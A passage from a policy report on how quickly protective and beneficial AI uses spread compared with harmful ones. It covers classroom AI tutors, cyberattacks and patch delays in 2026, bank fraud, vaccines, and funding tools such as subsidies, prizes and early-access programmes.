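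Parents' groups had campaigned for restrictions in both cities, but parents in general seem less hostile. In a national survey that Rubin describes, 77 percent wanted public schools to teach students to use AI effectively.

Students can easily get around a block on school devices. Common Sense Media reports that 44 percent of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had found a tool blocked at school, and 59 percent of those had used a personal device instead. About a quarter of these users had therefore bypassed a block. The survey does not measure how much the blocks reduced use, and blocks may well keep chatbots out of lessons. But students usually reach a school-licensed tutor through a school account, so a ban on every AI tool can remove the tutor completely while leaving ChatGPT on their phones. New York's list of approved tools avoids this problem in its high schools.

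### Whether AI helps students learn

Nearly seven in ten middle and high school students worry that using AI for schoolwork is eroding their critical thinking, according to *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026). An experiment in Turkey suggests they have reason to worry, at least about ordinary chatbots.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the experiment in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students at one high school took part in four math sessions in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced problems, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutoring version of the same model. The researchers had supplied the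 tutoring version with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and had instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A student who would have scored 60 points on the exam after practicing without AI would have scored about 50 after practicing with the ordinary chatbot. Many students just asked it for the answer, which was often wrong. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but that would not make students do the work themselves. The students also did not realize that the chatbot had harmed their learning, so they had no reason to stop using it.

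The tutoring version prevented the harm but did not improve exam results. Common Sense Media overstates the result when it says the experiment showed that tutoring models lead to better retention. The experiment took place in one school, and each exam came right after the practice, so it cannot show what happens over a year.

Other evidence is thin. Barnard and colleagues cite a review that found more than 800 papers on AI in schools, but only 20 strong causal studies. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American schools. In several of the studies they discuss, as in the Turkish experiment, students do better while they have AI but not always when they work alone.

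AI has done better when it helps a human tutor. In 2024, Rose Wang and colleagues tested an AI system, Tutor CoPilot, with hundreds of tutors who taught American schoolchildren online. When a student got stuck, the tutor could ask the system for a suggestion, such as a question that would expose the student's mistake, and edit it before sending. Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a session, and the gain was 9 points among students with lower-rated tutors. The system cost about $20 a year per tutor. But this trial, too, measured mastery mainly by short tests at the end of each session.

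A more recent trial went further by letting AI write the messages. Google and Eedi, a math teaching company, published the results in late 2025. Human tutors checked each message before 165 students in British secondary schools saw it, and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. On the next topic, these students solved 66 percent of new problems, compared with 61 percent for students who had human tutors alone. That is encouraging because the students had to apply what they had learned. But with so few students, the difference could be due to chance, and both companies had an interest in the result.

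Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study of medical students that supports the same conclusion. The students learned in one of four ways and then diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had both AI and feedback from lecturers did best. Those who had only AI scored lowest and were the most confident.

AI can also help students indirectly by saving teachers time. In a trial in England with 259 science teachers, those who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31 percent less time planning lessons, and reviewers found no drop in the quality of their materials. The benefit to students depends on how teachers use the time they save.

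Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68 percent use general tools such as ChatGPT and only 14 percent use AI tutors, which look safer for learning. Slow purchasing is one likely reason. Another may be students' own goals, since a student with homework due soon may prefer a chatbot that finishes it to a tutor that asks more questions. In the same survey, 63 percent of users said they got answers from AI, including 25 percent who used an answer unchanged.

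### Unapproved use in hospitals and offices

Workers in other public services also adopt AI before their employers do. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). The table shows the share who had used AI at work and the share who said their organization had adopted it.

| Workers | Had used AI | Organization had adopted AI |
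|---|---|---|
| Education, European Union | 86% | 22% |
| Education, United States | 83% | 32% |
| Education, Britain | 70% | 27% |
| Health care, European Union | 66% | 12% |
| Health care, United States | 75% | 38% |
| Health care, Britain | 58% | 33% |

These people had signed up for paid online surveys, so they probably use AI more than their colleagues. The EU health care figures come from fewer than a hundred people, and some workers may not know what their employer has bought. Even so, these problems don't easily explain such large gaps.

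People who use AI before their institution formally adopts it are not necessarily breaking a rule, and much of their use is routine. More than 70 percent of the generative AI users wrote emails with it, and working directly with the public was among the less common uses. But in a 2024 survey of about 1,000 British family doctors by Charlotte Blease and colleagues, 20 percent had used generative AI in their clinical work, and more than a quarter of those had used it to suggest possible diagnoses.

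Office workers also break rules about AI. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, nearly half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. Some had put sensitive company information into public tools. Such a leak mostly harms the employer or its customers, while the worker keeps the time saved. This makes the private test too lenient, as it does when a company harms outsiders.

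Formal adoption does not guarantee use either. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, report on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and public services, focusing on organizations that already offered AI. Four things influenced whether professionals used it:

- their own experience and biases
- what they thought the model could do and where it failed
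- the consequences for themselves, such as liability or extra work
- the effects they expected on their organization and on the people their decisions concerned

One doctor said colleagues became more interested after their hospital introduced a secure language model for everyone. In law, one participant said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT. Several participants liked being able to question a chatbot, which they cannot do with a risk score. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and some participants were researchers who work with professionals but do not practice themselves. Still, the interviews suggest that after an organization applies its version of the adoption rule, each professional applies another, with a personal q and L.

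Students rarely face such consequences, but some do fear being accused of cheating. That fear made 42 percent of British undergraduates less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 53 percent a year earlier. Overall use still rose, so the fear may affect how students use AI more than whether they use it.

### School systems that buy centrally

If purchasing rules hold back specialized tools, those tools should spread faster where one authority buys for every school. The Australian state of New South Wales built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, which asks students guiding questions instead of writing their essays. The state began a trial in 16 schools in early 2024 and opened the tool to all public school students from fifth grade up in October 2025. The rollout took about 20 months, which is fast for a large school system, and individual schools did not have to run their own tenders. Still,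 students had been able to use ChatGPT for almost three years by then.

But central buyers often choose a general tool. Estonia chose a version of ChatGPT for its national program, which started in September 2025 with students in grades 10 and 11. Miami-Dade, the third-largest American school district, introduced Google's Gemini for more than 100,000 high school students the same year. These products were ready to use, came from large suppliers and already had terms for schools. Central purchasing can therefore speed up the adoption of general tools as much as specialized ones, unless the buyer insists on a tool that makes students do the thinking.

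South Korea's government insisted on a specialized product and in March 2025 introduced AI textbooks that adapted lessons to each student. Teachers and parents complained about errors, extra work and screen time, and in August the legislature reduced the textbooks to optional materials. About half the schools using them had stopped by the next term. Purchasing rules seem to explain better why specialized tools arrive late than why people use them so little afterward.

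Specialized tools do not always need an institution to buy them. OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from published research, is free to verified US doctors. Advertisers pay for it, and the company says more than 40 percent of US physicians use it daily. This model would be hard to copy in schools because privacy laws and parents limit advertising to children. Students also have less reason than doctors to choose a tool that makes them think.

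## Whether dangerous uses spread faster than protective ones

Criminals can adopt AI as easily as students can. They don't need approval, a tender or a validation study, and if a tool fails on one target they can try it on another. A hospital or power company that wants to use AI to defend against them has to find the money, choose a supplier, test the product on systems that must keep running, and answer for any damage the product causes.

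In the adoption rule, a criminal's C and D are close to zero, and s is close to one because criminals keep what they steal. They lose little from errors unless the police catch them, so qL is small. The victims' losses are part of H, which criminals ignore. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) also argues that harmful uses of AI are often easier to build and deploy, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. If that is right, dangerous uses should usually spread first.

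### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period when attackers are using a new capability and defenders are not yet using a defense against it. Its length is the defenders' delay minus the attackers' delay, both counted from the day the capability becomes available.

| Months needed | Attackers | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the money | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Choosing a supplier | 0 | 1 | 4 |
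| Testing | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Installing and training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total delay | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Exposure window | | 3 | 13 |

If an unprotected organization has a 2 percent chance each month of being successfully attacked, the bank's risk over its window is about 6 percent and the hospital's is about 23 percent. New capabilities also keep arriving. If one arrives every six months, the bank is exposed half the time, while the hospital is soon always exposed to at least two.

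Real windows open and close gradually, because attackers and defenders don't all act at the same time and many defenses work only partly. A window can also be negative, if the defense was in place before the attack.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best test of the argument so far. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform both attack and defense within months. Software makers then released fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

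By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), though that phrase does not indicate how large the increase was. Attackers were combining cheap open models with software designed for testing an organization's own defenses. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI. In one case, an AI agent took 90 minutes to break into a health care organization in Argentina.

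AI has also uncovered many software flaws. Publicly recorded flaws get a CVE number, and one count lists 48,150 of these for all of 2025 and 97,664 for 2026 by November 14. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another count, by the security company VulnCheck, had passed 100,000 by November 13. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand that month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

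Software makers quickly adopted this protective use of AI. But a fix protects only the organizations that install it, and attackers can learn of the flaw from its release. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. VulnCheck, which had published the flaws, observed the attacks on decoy systems it set up in seven countries. In early December, none of OpenEMR's flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so a clinic that relied on the list would not have known that the fixes were urgent. The decoys do not show how many real clinics the attackers reached, or whether the attackers used AI.

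### How long organizations take to install fixes

Most organizations take weeks or months to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical ones. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security ratings company Bitsight, put the median time to fix known exploited flaws at 174 days. In December 2026 the NCSC advised organizations to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

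Banks can be slower than other organizations to fix flaws, unlike in the invented example. SecurityScorecard and the Cyentia Institute found in *The Fast and the Frivolous* (2022) that financial firms took a median of 426 days to fix half the flaws in their internet-facing systems, compared with 270 days for utilities. Those figures include many flaws that nobody exploits, so banks may still fix the important ones quickly. Figures for schools alone are scarce, but the software-testing company Veracode reported in 2025 that public sector organizations took an average of 315 days to fix half the flaws in their software, compared with 252 days for organizations in general.

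Delays in installing security fixes can disrupt hospital care. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, spread through computers that still had the flaw. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, according to Britain's National Audit Office, and forced hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

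A hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to adapt a security fix, and then take the scanner or infusion pump out of service to install it. Prior approval is only a small part of the problem, because the FDA generally does not require a new review for a change that only improves a device's security.

Martin summarizes a more general explanation from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker's program either gets in or it doesn't, so an automated attack gets immediate feedback on whether it worked. Defenders often have no clear sign of success. They also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it. In the report's terms, the attacker has a short feedback delay and a low qL, much like an advertiser, while the defender is closer to a hospital.

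A bad fix can itself cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airports. Johnson reports that in November 2026 American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to fix flaws found by AI. An organization may therefore have good reason to wait a few days to test an update.

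### Evidence that defenders are keeping up

The NCSC's warning also contains the best evidence against the argument. Good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack the NCSC had seen, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attacks were also easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

If ordinary updates, strong passwords and fewer internet connections would have stopped the attacks, the exposure window measures the victims' delay in adopting protections that had been available for years, rather than their delay in buying AI. AI made attacks easier, so organizations that had been getting away with poor security no longer could.

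Attackers also exploit few of the flaws that researchers find. By VulnCheck's count, the share has stayed near 1.4 percent while the number of flaws found has doubled. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent. The VulnCheck researcher behind those figures concluded that, for now, advanced AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

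Still, if the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total grows, the number exploited also grows. At 1.4 percent, 48,150 flaws would mean about 670 exploited ones, and 100,000 would mean 1,400. The share itself may be misleading, because recorded flaws have multiplied partly as a result of more organizations gaining the right to issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, omits it for this reason. Google's narrower count is probably more informative. It found 141 newly disclosed and exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

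The evidence on speed is mixed too:

- The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, Poireault reports.
- The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent, which is good news for defenders.
- The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

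The first and last figures differ so much that the two companies must be counting different sets of flaws. Either way, attackers who exploit a flaw within a week are faster than nearly every organization in the studies of how quickly flaws are fixed.

The 2026 evidence supports part of the argument. AI-assisted attacks rose before most organizations could respond, but the companies that write the software had started using AI-assisted defense even earlier. The longest delays were at the organizations that had to install the fixes.

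### Fraud at banks

Card fraud detection, which banks adopted early because they bear much of the loss, shows that defenders can move fast too.

The results are good, as far as anyone can measure them. In the first half of 2025, British banks stopped £870 million of unauthorized fraud, such as payments with stolen card details, according to the trade association UK Finance. That was 20 percent more than a year earlier, and equal to 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal this way, up from 67 pence in 2024. These industry estimates cover all of the banks' security systems, not only AI.

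Banks did worse against scams in which customers send the money themselves. Losses from these scams rose 12 percent in the same six months, to £257.5 million, even though banks now had to refund most victims. In these cases, the bank sees the real customer using the correct phone and password. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers worth about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. Having to refund victims gives banks a reason to buy better defenses, but it doesn't give them the data those defenses need to work.

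These totals show that banks kept up with stolen cards and fell somewhat behind on scams while generative AI was cheap and easy to get. They don't measure how well banks do against AI-assisted fraud in particular, because banks often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

Fraud detection also works for a government agency that bears its own losses. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Government agencies usually buy software slowly, as the Pentagon's experience shows, but the Treasury was protecting its own money.

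### How scale changes the balance

AI lets both attackers and defenders search for software flaws far more, and which side gains is not obvious. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of conflict to study what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, increases in investment by both sides favor the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

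A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of usable flaws is

100 × p × (1 − p)

When both sides search very little, the attacker finds few flaws, but the defender has missed most of those. More searching helps the attacker at first. Once each side's chance of finding a given flaw (p) passes 0.5, more searching mainly makes it likelier that the defender has already found whatever the attacker finds. If both sides find everything, the attacker has no flaws left to use.

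This assumes that every flaw the defender finds is fixed before an attacker arrives. If organizations install only a share f of the fixes by then, the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − fp).

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if all fixes are installed in time | Usable if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

In the last column, the balance never shifts in the defender's favor. As long as organizations install half of the fixes or fewer in time, every increase in searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. The benefit that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect at high investment therefore depends on organizations installing fixes as well as on software makers finding flaws. A software maker that finds every flaw in its products could still leave a hospital that is slow to install fixes worse off than before, because attackers would be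 finding every flaw too.

The example leaves out new code, which brings new flaws, and it treats all flaws as equally serious. But it fits two NCSC statements that seem to conflict. Chismon expects AI to benefit attackers more in the short term, while the agency, in its annual review, expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also burns away the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

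Other features of cyber conflict do not depend on scale. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. For example, defenders can observe their own networks and outnumber attackers, while attackers choose whom to strike and when. This list does not settle which side AI helps more, but it suggests that the answer will differ between a bank with staff monitoring its network overnight and a school with one part-time technician.

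### Preparing before a capability becomes cheap

Attackers rarely get a new AI capability as soon as it exists. The first system that can do something difficult is usually expensive, and only a few companies control it. Costs then fall until almost anyone can run a system that does the same. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because permanently stopping a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell.

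If defenders in the invented example can start preparing six months before the capability becomes cheap enough for attackers, the bank's window shrinks from 3 months to minus 3, so its defense is ready before the attacks begin. The hospital's window shrinks from 13 months to 7. A six-month head start is therefore enough for a fast organization, but a slow one would also have to shorten its own delay.

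Defenders can use the buffer only if they know what is coming and can get the tools they need. Early access programs are meant to provide both, and limits on releasing models may lengthen the buffer. Neither measure helps an organization that lacks the money or staff to install the tools.

The events of 2026 fit Toner's idea fairly well. Attacks began to rise about three months after the Five Eyes warning in June. Software makers used that time to find and fix flaws, but many of their customers probably could not have finished a purchase. The buffer has ended for attacks that cheap open models can now carry out.

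### Defenses against pandemics

Unlike a bank that blocks a stolen card, a hospital that spots a new virus early mostly protects people who will never be its patients, and it may lose money by raising the alarm. The same is true of countries. South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from the region. In terms of the adoption rule, the share of the benefit that South Africa captured was arguably negative.

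Vaccines have more customers, but their makers still capture little of their value. Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2021) that the capacity to make a course of vaccine was worth at least $5,800 to the world, while companies charged between $6 and $40 per course. Even at the highest price, companies captured less than 1 percent of that value.

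Before an outbreak, there may be almost no buyers for a vaccine. In 2005, Canadian and American scientists showed that an experimental Ebola vaccine protected monkeys. No company had a good reason to pay for large human trials, so the vaccine was not ready for the West African epidemic that began in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people. Regulators licensed it in 2019. COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, partly because governments promised in advance to buy them. Earlier research and the large number of patients available for trials also helped.

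AI can help design vaccines and treatments, and pick out unusual genetic sequences in sewage samples. But it mainly lowers the cost of invention, and the Ebola vaccine had already been invented. Someone still has to pay for the trials, the factory and the sampling network.

The exposure window is hard to estimate for pathogens because nobody knows how soon attackers could use AI to make one, or whether they could at all. Natural outbreaks provide a lower bound on the danger of waiting, because they occur without any new technology and defenses against them still arrive late.

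### Sector or captured benefit

Protections within the same sector often arrive at different times, which suggests that the sector is not the better guide to which ones arrive late.

| Sector | Protection that came early | Protection that came late |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Card fraud detection, where banks and merchants bear the losses | Checking that a transfer's named recipient matches the account, where customers bore most losses |
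| Vaccines | COVID-19 vaccines, which governments promised to buy | An Ebola vaccine with few likely buyers |
| Advertising | Better click predictions, which protect the platform's own revenue | Blocking scam ads, where victims or their banks bear the losses |

The banking case is the clearest. British banks introduced near-instant transfers in 2008, but the largest ones started checking recipients' names only in 2020, after a regulator had ordered it and many banks had agreed to refund blameless victims. The check is much simpler than a neural network. In the advertising row, click prediction shows that the platforms had the skill and data to move fast, though it isn't itself a protective use.

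In another example from finance, the credit bureau Equifax failed in March 2017 to install a fix for a flaw in its web software, and attackers used the flaw to steal records of about 147 million Americans. Most of these people were not customers of Equifax, which served lenders, so the company had less reason to protect their records than a bank has to protect its own money.

Captured benefit does not explain everything. Hospitals bear much of the cost when ransomware shuts them down, yet they have been slow to install free fixes. Their budgets, old equipment and need to keep running all lengthen D. The table also covers only a small selection of cases, and counterexamples surely exist.

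On this evidence, how much of the benefit an organization keeps for itself predicts which protections arrive late better than its sector does. The sector helps predict how long adoption takes once the organization has decided to go ahead. Both problems can delay the same protection, as with early outbreak detection in hospitals, where most of the benefit goes to outsiders and hospitals are slow to buy the product even when they want it.

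## Speeding protective and beneficial uses

Governments, foundations and AI companies have several tools for speeding up protective and beneficial uses of AI, each suited to a particular obstacle.

| Tool | Obstacle | Change in the adoption rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | High initial cost, or benefits that go to others | Lowers C or raises captured benefit, sV |
| Guaranteed purchase | No reliable buyers for a product that does not exist yet | Raises the developer's expected revenue |
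| Prize | Nobody knows whether the tool can work | Gives a first estimate of V |
| Early access | Attackers and defenders get a capability on the same day | Starts the defenders' delay, D, earlier |
| Regulatory test scheme | Slow or unclear rules | Lowers D |
| Liability safe harbor | Fear of lawsuits | Lowers L |
| Shared data | Too few records in any one place | Raises V and shortens feedback delay |

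A policy that addresses the wrong obstacle achieves little. Microsoft's fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited was free, so a subsidy for buying it would not have protected English hospitals, which needed staff and time to install it.

### Paying for adoption: electronic health records

The largest test of paying organizations to adopt a technology was the US HITECH Act of 2009, which offered hospitals money for using electronic health records. A hospital's payment started from a base of $2 million, rose with the number of patients it discharged, and shrank over four years. To qualify, the hospital had to show "meaningful use", for example by having doctors order drugs electronically. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to hospitals that didn't meet this requirement. The incentive lowered the cost of adoption (C), and the penalty made waiting more expensive.

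Some hospitals, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, did not qualify for the payments to adopt electronic records, so researchers could compare them with hospitals that did. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha followed both groups from 2008 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

| Hospitals | Yearly adoption rate before the payments | Yearly adoption rate after | Change, in points |
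|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible | 3.2% | 14.2% | 11.0 |
| 851 ineligible | 0.1% | 3.3% | 3.2 |

If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as it did at ineligible ones, the payments added the difference, 7.8 percentage points a year. Over five years, that is 39 points, or about 1,660 hospitals. The government paid hospitals about $21 billion, or roughly $13 million for each extra adopter. But psychiatric hospitals are a poor comparison for general hospitals, and the ineligible group had hardly begun to adopt before 2009.

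David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and colleagues reached a less favorable estimate in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2015). By 2011, 77 percent of the independent hospitals they studied had electronic records. They estimated that without the subsidy, 67 percent would have had them by then, and 77 percent by 2013. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost an estimated $48 million.

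The two studies cover different years, and their adoption rates are so far apart that they must also define electronic records differently. Both find that the money sped up adoption. The benefit of adopting sooner depends on what the hospitals did with the extra time.

*Association of Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability With Patient Interactions*, which uses a survey of 870 US doctors from 2017 and 2018, describes the usability of electronic health records as unacceptable to most of them. *EMR usability and patient safety* cites studies that link electronic records to clinical errors, delayed care and serious harm to patients. Such studies do not show that paper records would have been safer, and Miller and Tucker's estimate of fewer newborn deaths with electronic records suggests that they would not have been.

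The systems also exchanged records badly. A. Jay Holmgren, Vaishali Patel and Adler-Milstein found that in 2015 fewer than 30 percent of hospitals could send patients' records elsewhere and also find, receive and integrate records from outside. Congress had paid mainly for using the systems within each hospital. Software suppliers had little reason to make exchange easy, because a hospital that cannot move its records is less likely to switch to a competitor. Congress banned "information blocking" in 2016, seven years after it created the payments.

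A subsidy for AI could come with conditions from the start. For example, it might require hospitals to record a tool's results in a common format, so that they could pool the results and learn sooner whether the tool works.

Subsidies can be small if the government can find the right recipients. In the first section's example, a subsidy slightly above $10,000 a year would persuade the hospital to accept the extra integration cost, and society would gain $690,000 a year. But it is hard to tell that hospital apart from the many that would buy the tool anyway.

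### Guaranteed purchase: vaccines

A subsidy for users helps little when nobody has made the product. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets their standard, and they pay nothing if nobody does.

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. From 2009, manufacturers could sign ten-year contracts to supply poor countries. They received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their doses and at most $3.50 for the rest. The higher price helped pay for factories, and the cap kept the vaccine affordable afterward.

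Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. To judge how much the commitment added, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached many of the same countries without a commitment. In those countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate about five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did.

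That comparison uses only one other vaccine, and Kremer was an early advocate of such commitments. Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light, argued that much of the money went to companies for vaccines they had already developed. GSK and Pfizer were close to approval when the program began, so it can't have sped up their research much, though it could still have led them to build more capacity for poor countries. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, later offered its vaccine for $2 a dose, which suggests that donors could eventually have paid less.

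Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, combined purchase guarantees with direct funding. According to GAO, the government had committed at least $13 billion by the end of 2020. It paid several companies to run trials and make doses at the same time, and accepted that it would have to throw the doses away if a trial failed. This saved months, because a company spending its own money would normally wait for the trial results before starting large-scale production.

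How much the program added is disputed because Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to be authorized, took none of the program's development money. Pfizer did have a US promise of $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, but global demand was so high that it might well have gone ahead without that promise. The program probably made more difference to Moderna, a much smaller company that relied on federal money for its trials and factories. There is no good comparison group, because nearly every rich country made advance purchases.

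Britain is now using this method for AI hardware, and has set aside £150 million for an advance market commitment to buy new kinds of AI chips, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). The same method could support protective software. For example, a health ministry might promise a yearly fee for every hospital covered by an outbreak detection system that passes an independent test. The ministry would have to write the test in advance, including how many false alarms to allow. The sepsis dispute shows that it can be hard to agree even on what counts as a case.

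### Prizes: the AI Cyber Challenge

Purchase commitments work best when the buyer can describe the product precisely. A prize can be useful earlier, when nobody knows what the technology can do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The top three teams shared $8.5 million.

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Together, they found 54 of these and patched 43, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). That is 86 and 68 percent of the total, up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws already in the code and supplied 11 patches for them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and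 each task cost about $152, excluding the cost of developing the systems.

The winners had to release their systems for anyone to use. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who applied the systems to important software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 of that, or $10,000 per flaw.

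Operators of critical infrastructure were harder to persuade. Theori, the third-place team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the software would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. The biggest success was a project with the US health department, in which the second-place team, Trail of Bits, worked with hospitals and suppliers to fix flaws in medical devices. The prize had shown that the technology worked and had made it free, but each operator still had to go through its own purchasing and security process.

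DARPA's contest has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much progress came from the prize. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, offers better evidence on the effect of prizes. It examines a century of farm machinery prizes awarded by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it was not simply picking fields that were already doing well. Prizes attracted many more entrants and improved the quality of patents, and medals had more effect than money.

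### Early access: Glasswing

AI companies can also choose who gets a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers.

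Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. These are the figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

AI has made flaws much easier to find, but not much easier to check and fix. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and the outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the findings.

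VulnCheck judges the results more harshly. In Anthropic's public ledger, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

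Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are only the patched flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's total of 629 also includes patches that maintainers released without replying to its report. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in September. By that measure, maintainers patched about 200 more in two months, not 15. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in the argument.

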